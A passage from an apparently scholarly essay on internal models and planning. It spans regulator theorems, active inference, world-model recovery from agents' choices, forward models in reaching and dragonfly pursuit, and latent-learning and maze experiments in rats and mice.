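- Her decision might simply *be* a new disposition to behave in a certain way. This could work for a simple intention, such as inviting a friend to dinner on next seeing her, but the holiday plan is too vague at first to specify any particular action.

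Schlosser presents this as an inference to the only plausible explanation available, without claiming to prove that no other is possible.

Planning, in the sense of working out what actions would lead to, fits Clark and Toribio's original list more directly, since the outcome of an action that no one has taken is absent. Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin have replied that we might imagine absent things by re-enacting past perceptions, without representing anything. Schlosser doubts that this can explain hypothetical reasoning. But suppose it can, and an animal at a junction re-enacts trips down both corridors, then takes the one whose re-enactment went better. The animal would be using the re-enactments as an internal model to find out what each choice leads to.

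### A thermostat with beliefs

Virgo and colleagues accept that many successful systems have no obvious model in them, but they still prove a new good regulator theorem. They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines, which repeat three steps:

1. The agent's internal state x determines its action: a = r(x).
2. The action changes the environment's state from y to y′ and produces a sensor reading s: (y′, s) = e(y, a).
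3. The reading changes the agent's state: x′ = u(x, s).

An observer then chooses a *good set*, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as satisfactory. A *regulating set* is a non-empty subset of the good set that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat whose good set is every temperature from 19 to 25 °C. To see how the definitions apply, suppose the temperature is always a whole number of degrees, and each step raises it by one degree if the heater is on and lowers it by one if the heater is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20 °C or below, switches it off at 24 °C or above, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is.

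The good set has 14 combinations, because the heater can be on or off at each of seven temperatures. Two of them lead directly out of the set. If the heater is on at 25 °C, the room reaches 26 °C before the thermostat can react, and if the heater is off at 19 °C, the room falls to 18 °C. The other 12 combinations lead only to one another, so they form the largest regulating set. The smallest regulating set has eight combinations, which the thermostat cycles through.

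An observer can turn either set into beliefs by listing the temperatures that go with each state of the thermostat:

| Thermostat's state | Belief from the largest set | Belief from the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 19 to 24 °C | 20 to 23 °C |
| Heater off | 20 to 25 °C | 21 to 24 °C |

These beliefs have to change as a reasoner's would. Suppose the observer uses the largest set, the heater is on and the room is at 24 °C. When the temperature rises to 25 °C, the thermostat reads it and switches the heater off. The observer then attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is between 20 and 25 °C. A person would remember the exact reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget such details, provided the new belief still includes every possibility a careful reasoner would leave open.

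They prove that, for a given good set and regulating set, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof covers agents that cannot observe their whole environment, but it assumes that the agent and environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps.

Some of the beliefs it covers are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and no sensor, so its attributed belief never changes. The same would be true of a heater with no switch in a room that loses heat exactly as fast as the heater supplies it. A detective who eliminates suspects as evidence comes in is at the other extreme. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since it alternates between two overlapping beliefs.

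This theorem uses a different idea of a model from Conant and Ashby's. Their regulator *is* a model, because its behaviour is a simplified version of the system's. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has developed this idea, writes that an agent is a model of its world rather than having one. The thermostat in the new theorem *has* a model, because its states stand for beliefs about the room.

But the observer helps supply this model, because someone who chose a different good set or regulating set would attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues say the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but they deny that any one interpretation belongs to the system alone. The function e, which specifies what heating would do, is part of the interpretation and describes the room. The thermostat contains no record that heating raises the temperature by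 one degree, so nobody could change that record and see whether the thermostat behaved differently.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the *internal model principle*, which goes back to work by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in the 1970s. For example, suppose a stabiliser cancels a ship's rolling in a perfectly regular swell. Once the deck is level, the sensors detect no error, but the stabiliser still has to push against the waves in rhythm with them. It can no longer get that rhythm from the error, so it must generate the rhythm itself.

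Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind a general version of the principle:

1. The environment runs by itself and disturbs the thing to be controlled, which the controller senses and acts on.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, changes in the controller no longer depend on what the controller senses.
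4. In the long run, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The first three assumptions imply that the controller works as a simplified version of the whole system, including the controller itself. Adding the fourth implies that it works as a simplified version of the environment alone. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify. They also consider the third strong, because a controller that allows a margin of error in noisy conditions has to keep reacting to stay within that margin. The thermostat violates the third assumption even without noise, because between 19 and 25 °C the reading still determines whether the heater switches, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

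Where the principle does apply, the "model" is a mapping that an engineer defines from the whole system to the controller. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish this from an internal model that is an actual mechanism inside the controller. They prove that whenever such a mapping exists, an observer can also interpret the controller as updating beliefs, although the updates don't depend on what the controller observes. The stabiliser seems to have more of a model than the thermostat does, since its rhythm corresponds to the swell and would continue for a while without it. But the rhythm predicts only the swell. Predicting what would happen if the stabiliser pushed harder would take what motor control researchers call a forward model.

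### Correcting the present and evaluating the future

Friston and others have built a theory of behaviour, *active inference*, in which organisms act to reduce free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly an organism's model fits what it senses. The theory has two versions of free energy, which separate a thermostat from a chess player, even though this general description might seem to put them in the same category.

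*Variational free energy* concerns present sensations. If a system expects 22 °C and senses 19 °C, it can reduce the mismatch by changing its estimate or by turning on the heat. *Expected free energy* concerns courses of action that the system has not yet taken. The system predicts what it would sense if it followed each one, and gives a worse score to courses whose predicted results are far from what it prefers or would leave it uncertain about the state of the world. It then favours the course with the best score. (In this literature a "policy" usually means such a course of action, rather than a rule giving an action for each state.)

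In 2020 Andrew Corcoran, Giovanni Pezzulo and Jakob Hohwy used this difference to decide which organisms count as cognitive. They reserve cognition for organisms that can detach themselves from the present and consider what would happen if they acted in various ways. Bacteria don't qualify, although they adjust their behaviour flexibly to their surroundings. Of the five conditions, cognition in this sense requires consequence content, offline use and comparison.

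The distinction between systems that score possible futures and systems that don't is useful, and it explains why correcting an error is not yet planning, however well a system does it. But an observer may be able to describe a system as scoring possible futures when nothing inside it does so, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which systems do this and still have to look for the predictions inside them.

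### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

A thermostat has only one goal, so a fixed rule can work well. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider agents that can pursue many goals. They are responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no other. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term *world model* is still ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities.

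Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the state in full and does not choose at random.
- Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or either-or combinations of such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*, n.
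- For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate.

They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

The proof gives a method for extracting a transition probability from the agent's choices. Suppose that a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a choice of two goals, both of which require it to turn and then push the door ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose the more likely result.

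The chance of at most six openings is about 0.35, so when r is 6 the robot should turn right. The chance of at most seven is about 0.62, so when r is 7 it should turn left. The observer asks about every r from 0 to 10, sees the robot switch at 7, and infers that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes would narrow the range. A less competent robot might switch slightly too early or too late, so the accuracy of the estimate also depends on the robot's failure rate.

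If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the door, with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at depth 101 is at most about 0.2. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is nearly five times the probability, so a competent agent may never have learned about it.

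Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

If an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices don't show how large these probabilities are. If pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling, the best choice is to push, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent chooses perfectly for one-step goals, each transition probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The thermostat is in much the same position, since it only has to get right whether to heat now.

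### Agents that cannot see everything

The theorem did not cover agents that observe only part of the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to such agents, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between just two sequences.

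The extension to hidden states is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can tell when it has reached them. After its first choice, the agent can move at random and still have the best possible chance of success. It only has to identify which of the two goals is likelier, which requires the hidden probability. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing the underlying world.

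Nayebi (2026) takes this second route in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. In his tests, the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. If one bet would succeed 90% of the time and the other 10%, an agent that achieves 96% of the best possible success rate can choose the wrong bet only about 4.5% of the time. So a successful agent has to remember whatever in its past distinguishes situations that call for different bets. But different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so the agent's success doesn't generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities.

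The two results are compatible because Cifuentes's agents have goals about the hidden states, while Nayebi's agents bet on observations. Nayebi's setup seems closer to an animal's situation, since an animal has to learn from what it can sense. He also weakens the original assumption about competence, requiring agents to do well only on average over the goals in the test.

### Whether the agent uses the recovered model

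Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose the robot at the door just looks up its first move in a table with 11 rows, one for each r from 0 to 10. The first seven rows contain "right" and the other four contain "left". An observer can recover the door's probability from this table as accurately as from a robot that calculates the odds. But no row describes the door, and the robot never works out what would happen if it pushed, although whoever filled in the table may have.

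Such a table may be feasible only because the example is tiny. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. At large depths, no physical agent could store a separate response to each goal, so one that did well on all of them would have to calculate many of its responses. It could do this by storing the transition probabilities and planning with them, which would take less memory than a table. This is a good reason to *expect* a usable model in a very general agent. But it relies on memory limits that aren't among the theorem's assumptions, and the agent might calculate its responses in some other way.

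An intervention could distinguish the two robots. Suppose one robot stores the number 0.7 and uses it to calculate the chances of both goals. If an experimenter changed the number to 0.2, the robot would switch from right to left at r = 2 instead of r = 7, so five of its answers would change together. The experimenter would have to rewrite five rows of the other robot's table to produce the same behaviour.

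Richens and colleagues worry that using interventions of this kind as evidence for a world model is circular, because, they argue, an agent that responds sensibly to a changed representation must already have a causal model of the world. This might be a problem for a proof that assumed sensible responses. An experimenter doesn't have to assume them, because the robot may fail to respond, or may respond in a way we wouldn't predict from the new number.

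## Arm movements and insect pursuit: prediction without planning

When a person reaches quickly for a cup, her brain learns where her hand is late, because signals from her eyes, muscles and joints take time to arrive and be processed. Estimates of the delay in using vision to correct a movement range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (Miall, Christensen and colleagues, 2007). A hand moving at one metre per second travels 15 cm in 150 milliseconds, so if she waited to see it arrive before stopping it, she would knock the cup over. Many researchers think the brain compensates for the delay by predicting what its commands will do to the body. This requires a part that specifies the consequences of actions, which the thermostat and Watt's governor lack. A brain could have such a part without using it to plan.

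### The copy of the command

*The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) describes a long-running dispute about how the brain controls fast movements. One side thought the brain works out nearly the whole sequence of commands in advance and uses the senses only for small adjustments at the end. The other side thought the brain keeps comparing where the hand is with where it should be, and reduces the difference. The first method copes badly if someone bumps the arm halfway, and the second suffers from the delay in sensory feedback.

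A third possibility adds a *forward model*, which takes the current state of the arm and a command and predicts the state that will follow. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an *efference copy*, to the forward model, which can predict where the hand is going before sensory feedback arrives. The part that issues the commands works in the opposite direction, from a goal to a command that should achieve it. Only the forward model specifies what an action leads to, so the two differ in much the same way as the transition table and the policy table for the Underground.

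The predictions go wrong if nothing corrects them, since muscles tire and small errors add up. A standard method of correction is the *Kalman filter*, which engineers use to track things they can't measure exactly. In its simplest form, for the position of a hand along a line, it has two steps:

prediction = previous estimate + expected effect of the command

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed position − prediction)

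K is the *Kalman gain*, which sets how much weight the senses get. It equals the variance of the prediction's errors divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the senses' errors.

Suppose the last estimate put the hand 20 cm from its starting point, and the command should move it another 5 cm. The prediction is 25 cm, but the sensory reading is 28 cm. If predictions are typically off by 1 cm and sensory readings by 2 cm, the variances are 1 and 4, so K is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The new estimate is 25 + 0.2 × 3 = 25.6 cm. Its typical error is about 0.9 cm, smaller than that of either source alone. If K were 1, the estimate would equal the sensory reading, and if K were 0, it would equal the prediction.

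This example treats the sensory report as current. Real reports arrive late, so the brain would have to compare each one with its estimate for the moment the report describes, then update the result using the commands it has sent since.

Grush's main evidence that people do something like this is an experiment that Daniel Wolpert and colleagues published in 1995. People moved a hand without seeing it and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone, and the error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to one second, then shrank for longer movements. Wolpert and colleagues argued that neither the senses nor the copied commands could produce this pattern alone, but a Kalman filter could. The filter's estimate at first depends almost entirely on a slightly biased prediction, whose errors build up until feedback from the arm starts to correct them.

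### Disturbing the cerebellum

If the brain continuously predicts where the hand is, disrupting the prediction should make people reach as if the hand were still where it had been a moment earlier. Miall and colleagues tested this by stimulating the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that receives signals from the limbs and copies of motor commands.

The participants looked at a target in front of them, lifted their right index finger from a key and moved it slowly to the right. Goggles then blocked their view of the hand and the target. After another 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, a sound signaled them to reach up and to the left for the target as fast as they could. On half of the trials, chosen at random, a coil delivered three magnetic pulses over the right side of the cerebellum in the 150 milliseconds after the sound.

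The hand was moving to the right, so an out-of-date estimate would place it too far left, and a reach planned from there would start rotated clockwise. In 32 participants, the pulses rotated the start of the reach clockwise by 5.13° on average. Miall and colleagues then traced the hand's normal path backwards to find the position from which that direction would have been correct. It was about 4 cm to the left, where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier. When 13 people started by moving to the left instead, the error was 2.84° counterclockwise, and the estimate was 134 milliseconds out of date. When people held the hand still before reaching, its old and current positions were the same, and the error was no larger than in the control conditions.

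Reaches from a still hand also help to rule out other explanations. If the pulses had made people forget where the target was, or had disrupted the part of the brain that works out commands, these reaches should have gone wrong too, and they didn't. The pulses were loud and uncomfortable, and they made people start to reach about 93 milliseconds sooner. But a startling noise made people start sooner by a similar amount without changing the direction of the reach.

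The error reversed when the hand moved the other way, which is good evidence that the pulses disrupted an estimate of the hand's position. But the results don't show that the estimate comes from copied commands. The hand was moving steadily, so the cerebellum could have extrapolated from the last sensed position and speed. Miall and colleagues say they assume that a forward model is responsible. Having people reverse the first movement just before the sound might show which explanation is right, because an estimate based only on extrapolation would continue in the old direction for a while.

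### How dragonflies keep their prey in view

Dragonflies catch insects in mid-air in about half a second, usually from below. In a 2015 *Nature* study, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues concluded that dragonflies rely on internal models to do this. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, where they worked, the researchers fixed reflective markers to dragonflies' heads and bodies and filmed them chasing fruit flies or a bead on a pulley. The dragonflies often turned to line up with the prey's path, even when the prey had not changed course. Each turn would have swept the prey's image across the eye, but the dragonfly rotated its head to keep the image centred.

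*Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, an earlier conference abstract by Mischiati, Lin and colleagues, reports that the prey drifted by about 5° relative to the head, compared with 13° relative to the body. The largest disturbance came from the dragonfly's own wingbeats, which rocked its body, and the head compensated with almost no delay. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a review, puts the lag in keeping the prey centred at about 4 milliseconds, which is too short for the dragonfly to see the image move and then react.

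Prediction is not the only way to respond that quickly. The abstract leaves open a "predictive or proprioceptive" mechanism, where proprioception is the sensing of the body's own position and movement. Organs that detect the body's rotation could drive the neck muscles directly, without a model. However, the review reports that the head also cancels the drift caused by the dragonfly and its prey moving relative to each other. A sensor of body rotation would not detect this drift, so direct control by such sensors is less likely to be the full explanation. The review takes this as a sign that the dragonfly has both a forward model of its own manoeuvres and an estimator that extrapolates the prey's motion.

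The interception itself is weaker evidence. A dragonfly heads for where its prey is going to be, which seems to require a prediction, but a simple rule can produce the same flight. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation*, filmed robber flies and killer flies, which are only 6 and 4 mm long, as they attacked moving beads and other targets. The researchers compared the flies' paths with simulations of three rules. Only *proportional navigation*, which also guides most modern missiles, explained when and how much the flies turned:

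rate of turn = N × rate at which the direction to the prey rotates

If the direction to the prey stays the same while the distance shrinks, the fly and its prey are going to collide. If that direction starts to rotate at 10° per second, a robber fly, whose N is about 3, turns at 30° per second after a delay of about 28 milliseconds. Killer flies use an N of about 1.5 and respond after about 18 milliseconds. The rule is reactive and doesn't involve calculating where the fly and its prey will meet. The fly does have to allow for its own rotation when it measures the direction to the prey, and a copied command could help with that.

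Fabian and colleagues didn't test dragonflies, so their results don't refute Mischiati's. According to the review, proportional navigation and several other strategies fit dragonflies' flight paths about equally well. The case for internal models in dragonflies therefore rests mainly on the timing of their head movements and on the turns they make when the prey has not changed course.

Dragonfly pursuit is also better described as prediction than as planning. *Dragonflies predict and plan their hunts* (Combes, 2015) uses the word "plan", and the turns are well organised. But a dragonfly could make them with one learned or built-in routine, and the published findings described here contain no evidence that it works out the outcomes of different turns before choosing one.

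### Disconnecting the model from the body

Grush calls a forward model an *emulator* and argues that the brain uses emulators of the body and its surroundings for much more than steadying movements. The same circuits can produce motor imagery, the imagined feeling of making a movement, when the emulator predicts how a movement would feel without the movement happening. For this, the Kalman gain has to drop to zero, so that the senses stop correcting the emulator, and something has to block the commands before they reach the muscles.

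According to a rival theory, imagery is just activity in the areas of the brain that issue commands. Grush compares this to a pilot who moves her hands and feet without an aircraft or a flight simulator. Commands alone don't specify what a movement would feel like, so something has to translate them, as the simulator does for the pilot.

Grush finds some support in phantom limbs. People who lose an arm often still feel it, and some can move the phantom at will. Those who cannot had often lived with a paralysed arm for some time before the amputation. Grush suggests that during the paralysis the emulator adapted to predict that the arm would stay still whatever the command, and that it kept making that prediction after the amputation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pattern has exceptions and Grush learned of it from a colleague's personal report.

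Grush's *In defense of some "cartesian" assumption concerning the brain and its operation* (2003) uses emulators to answer philosophers who deny that thinking requires representations. He says their arguments assume that the brain controls movement by simple feedback, as Watt's governor controls an engine. An emulator can instead run offline and predict what would happen if the body moved in a certain way.

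Grush and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed in 1999 that representation in the full sense requires an inner stand-in that can be decoupled from what it stands for. Motor imagery is a clear example, because the emulator runs while the arm stays still. Steadying a reach is a less clear one, because the emulator runs slightly ahead of the senses but remains tied to a movement that is taking place. Bechtel uses "representation" more broadly in his view of the governor, so the proposal is partly a decision about terminology. It is useful here because planning needs a stand-in that can be decoupled in this way.

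Being able to run a forward model offline is still not enough for planning. Pezzulo's *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation* explains that a forward model usually predicts only a short way ahead, so to foresee more distant effects the brain must chain many predictions while holding back the motor commands. But someone who lies in bed imagining a tennis serve may be chaining predictions without deciding anything.

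### Murphy

Murphy, a robot that Bartlett Mel described in the 1980s, used its predictions to choose a movement. It had to move its arm past obstacles and grasp an object with its hand. The arm had a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist, and moved in a single plane. A camera filmed the scene and sent the image to a grid of 64 by 64 units, one for each pixel.

According to Grush, Murphy worked in two stages:

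1. It moved the real arm about, often getting stuck and backing up. Each unit in the grid received the camera's signal, signals from neighbouring units and a copy of the motor command. From these the grid learned which image would follow a given image and command.
2. It then disconnected the arm and the camera, and sent commands to the grid alone. The image of the arm moved as the real arm would have done. If it ran into an obstacle, Murphy backed up and tried another way. When it found a clear path, it reconnected the arm and carried out the whole movement in one go.

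The second stage is planning, because Murphy rejects a path based on what the grid predicts, before the real arm has hit anything. Murphy never used the grid to steady a movement in progress, although Grush points out that it could have. So a system can plan with a forward model without using it to control movement from moment to moment, and the reverse is also possible.

Murphy's model predicts pixels from pixels, and nothing in it corresponds to an elbow. The same pixel may show part of the hand at one moment and an obstacle at the next. In a commentary printed with Grush's article, Mark Wexler doubts that this method would work for most movements. When someone steps sideways past a cube, the way its image changes shape depends on the cube's depth, which the first image may not reveal. Murphy avoids this problem because its arm stays in one plane. In more complex surroundings, a planner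 would probably need a model of the objects themselves.

### How small a model can be

Grush's theory ought to apply to insects too, but their brains have little room for detailed models. Webb (2004), in *Small brains and minimalist emulation*, asks when an internal model becomes too simple to count as a model. A small brain might make only rough predictions, or high-level ones. For example, it could assume that the command "rotate ten degrees left" turns the body ten degrees left, without modelling any muscles. In Webb's extreme case, the command is just the goal and the predicted perception is just that the animal has achieved it, so "predicting" means copying the goal. She adds that much of the evidence for emulators can't distinguish a detailed model from a very simple process that predicts well enough.

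Grush allows for two kinds of emulator. One is a lookup table that stores earlier commands with the sensations that followed them and returns the closest match. The other, which he calls an *articulated* model, has variables that affect each other as the real quantities do. For example, one group of neurons might stand for the angle of the elbow and another for the arm's resistance to being turned. He says either kind would work for steadying a movement, provided its predictions are right.

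The difference should appear when the body changes. Suppose someone straps a weight to her wrist. An articulated model could adjust its one variable for the arm's inertia, which would change its predictions for many movements at once, including some she had not yet tried with the weight. A plain lookup table would have to learn the new results one by one. The test is imperfect because a table that fills gaps by averaging nearby entries would also generalise to some extent.

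If content is what makes something a model, as Butlin argues, even the lookup table is a model, because it specifies what each command leads to. The copied goal isn't one, because it predicts success for every command and so could never give an animal a reason to prefer one command to another. For a theory of planning, this seems the most useful place to draw Webb's line, although it means that some very crude mechanisms count as models.

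### From steadying a movement to planning one

A forward model that only steadies a reach meets some of the five conditions, and comparing it with imagery and with Murphy shows what the others add:

| Condition | Steadying a reach | Imagining a reach | Murphy finding a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Yes, if the model is articulated | Yes, if the model is articulated | Yes, between patterns of pixels |
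| Consequence content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offline use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal use | Yes, on the course of the movement | Not necessarily | Yes, by design |
| Comparison | No | Not necessarily | Yes, once it rejects a path |

In the first column, causal use is the entry most open to dispute. Disrupting the estimate of the hand changed the direction people reached but not their target. The model helped carry out an action they had already chosen.

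To plan with the same model, a brain would have to run it on commands it has not sent, far enough ahead for the results to matter. It would also have to judge those results and use that judgement to choose which command to send to the muscles. Suppose the cup stands behind a vase. A forward model helps to steady the woman's hand whichever way she reaches round the vase. She is planning if she first runs the model for reaching left and for reaching right, then goes right because the model predicts that reaching left would knock over the vase.

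## Rats and mice in mazes: flexible choice and hippocampal sequences

A rat at a fork in a maze faces much the same choice as the woman reaching round the vase, but it can't report whether it imagined both ways before it set off. Psychologists have therefore looked for changes to a maze, or to the food in it, that a planner would handle better than an animal with only habits. These tests are good evidence that rodents use an internal model. At a junction, activity in a rat's hippocampus can represent successive places ahead of it, but it is less certain that this activity is how rodents use the model.

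### Learning a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists thought that a rat learned a maze by forming connections between what it sensed and what it did. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recall a popular analogy of the time, a telephone switchboard that links incoming sensory signals to movements. On this theory, food at the end of the maze strengthened the connections that produced the correct turns. Edward Tolman thought the theory left out what the animal knew about the maze.

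*Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes an experiment that Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. Three groups of rats ran a difficult maze, and the researchers counted each group's wrong turns every day. The first group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. The second never found food and improved only somewhat. The third found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second, then found food from day 11 onwards. Its errors dropped by the next day, and it went on to make fewer than the first group.

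If food had to strengthen each correct turn, the third group should have been no further along on day 11 than the first group was on day 1. The same would be true of a learner that stores only cached values, because no turn had been rewarded before day 11. The rats must have stored something else about the maze, and Tolman called this *latent learning*.

The experiment doesn't establish that the rats had stored a map. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the common claims that latent learning proves reinforcement unnecessary and that only a cognitive map can explain it. The unfed rats did improve a little, so something may have rewarded them, such as getting out of the maze. They might then have had weak preferences for the right turns, which the food might have given them a reason to act on. A successor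 representation would also explain the result, since an animal can learn which places follow which without any food. Tolman's own position is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that philosophers and psychologists distort his 1948 paper on cognitive maps when they interpret it as an early work of modern cognitive psychology.

### Detours and shortcuts

Tolman and Honzik's detour test is harder to explain without a model. Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) describe the maze in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*. It had three paths from a junction to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and Path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared their last stretch before the food.

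During training, the experimenters often put a barrier on Path 1 before it joined Path 2. The rats ran into it, went back to the junction and usually took Path 2. For the final test, the experimenters moved the barrier to the stretch that Paths 1 and 2 shared. A rat with a fixed order of preference would again try Path 1, return and take Path 2, which had always worked. Tolman and Honzik reported that the rats tended to go straight to Path 3.

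This result counts against a simple habit and against cached values, because Path 2 had worked better than Path 3 in the past. It is also hard to explain with a successor representation, in which Path 2 would still lead to the food until more trips had changed the stored summary. A rat that knows how the paths connect can work out that the barrier closes both Path 1 and Path 2.

Martinet and colleagues built a simulated rat that solves the problem without imagining any journey from start to finish. Its artificial prefrontal cortex, named after a region at the front of the brain, contains units for places and links between the units for neighbouring places. A signal starts at the food and spreads back through these links, getting weaker at each one. If it halves at every link and the three paths are 4, 6 and 8 links long, it reaches the junction at 1/16 of its original strength by Path 1,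 1/64 by Path 2 and 1/256 by Path 3. The rat takes Path 1 because its signal is strongest. A barrier on the stretch shared by Paths 1 and 2 blocks the signal along both, leaving only the one along Path 3.

This is a breadth-first search like the Underground program's, but it starts from the goal. In a maze four times as large, the signal faded into noise before it reached the junction, a limit that a real brain might share. The simulated rats then lost their preference for the right detour, unless they also had a coarser map whose units covered whole alleys.

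In Tolman's other well-known test, a 1946 study of shortcuts, he and two colleagues taught rats a winding route to food, then closed it and opened 18 other alleys. According to Ormrod, few rats chose the alleys next to the closed one, and the most popular alley pointed towards the food. But Wilson and Wilson (2018) point out in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* that a light hung above the food throughout. The rats may simply have headed for the light. People who explored Wilson and Wilson's virtual copies of the mazes, which had no distinctive cue near the goal, did not choose the most direct corridor. People may not behave like rats in this task, but the light alone makes the original result poor evidence for a map.

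A convincing test of a new route therefore needs several controls listed in *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain*. The animal has to take the route on its first attempt, without relying on a previously rewarded response. There must be no cue that it has learned to associate directly with the goal. It also shouldn't be able to succeed by *path integration*, which means tracking its own turns and distances to work out the direction of the goal.

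### Spoiling the reward

Another kind of test keeps the route the same and changes the value of the reward. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until the rats refused it. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced nothing. Rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free ones.

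Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats couldn't have learned that pressing led to something unpleasant, because no pellets came. A cached value for pressing would have stayed the same, just as the value of corridor B did after the animal saw the empty room, so the rats must have known which food the lever produced. This procedure, *outcome devaluation*, became the standard way to separate goal-directed action from habit because it changes what an outcome is worth without letting the animal relearn the action.

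The result depends on how long the rats have trained. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. The usual explanation is that pressing gradually becomes a habit. So a rat pressing the same lever may be using a prediction in its first week and a stored response later.

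Devaluation is good evidence for consequence content, but with one lever the rat only has to predict a single step and doesn't have to compare two courses of action. The test also produces very little data, because the rat soon learns that the lever has stopped working. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) set out to solve this problem with a task in which nearly every trial requires a new route.

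### Mice in a maze that changes

The maze is a grid of 36 towers, about a metre across, with removable walkways between neighbouring towers. Each tower has a light and a water port. On each trial one tower lights up, and the mouse has to walk there and poke the port to get water. Then another tower, chosen at random, lights up. The start and the goal change every time, so a memorised route is little use.

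The main alternative to planning in this task is *vector navigation*, moving in the direction of the goal regardless of where the walkways lead. In most layouts the two strategies usually lead to the same step, so Pereira and colleagues searched 170,000 computer-generated layouts for ones in which they often led to different steps. The layouts in which the strategies differed most often tended to consist of one long path folded into the grid, so that the mouse mostly had to decide which way to go along it. The researchers used one such layout, Maze A, and another, Maze B, in which many smaller obstacles made the strategies differ.

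Eight mice navigated four maze layouts. The first had every possible walkway, so heading for the goal always worked. The second was a hand-designed maze, and the third and fourth were Mazes A and B. The researchers looked at junctions where the next step on the shortest path differed from the step toward the goal. On the first day in the hand-designed maze, the mice chose the shortest path only slightly more often than chance, but they improved sharply on the second day. In Maze A they were well above chance from the first day and kept improving. In Maze B they performed at a high level from the first day onward.

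To estimate how much each strategy contributed, Pereira and colleagues fitted a model that gives every possible step a score:

score = b₁ × (reduction in path distance) + b₂ × (reduction in straight-line distance) + b₃ × (1 unless the step is a U-turn)

The chance that the mouse takes a step is e raised to the power of that step's score, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each available step's score. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure how strongly each consideration affects the mouse's choice.

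Suppose the goal is two towers to the east, but the tower immediately to the east is a dead end, and the shortest path starts to the north and takes four steps. A step east cuts the straight-line distance by 1 but adds 1 to the path. A step north cuts the path by 1 and adds about 0.24 to the straight-line distance. If b₁ is 1.5 and b₂ is 0.5, a mouse that doesn't turn back goes north about 92% of the time. If the two weights are the other way round, it goes north only about 30% of the time. (The published model also rescales the distances before it weighs them.)

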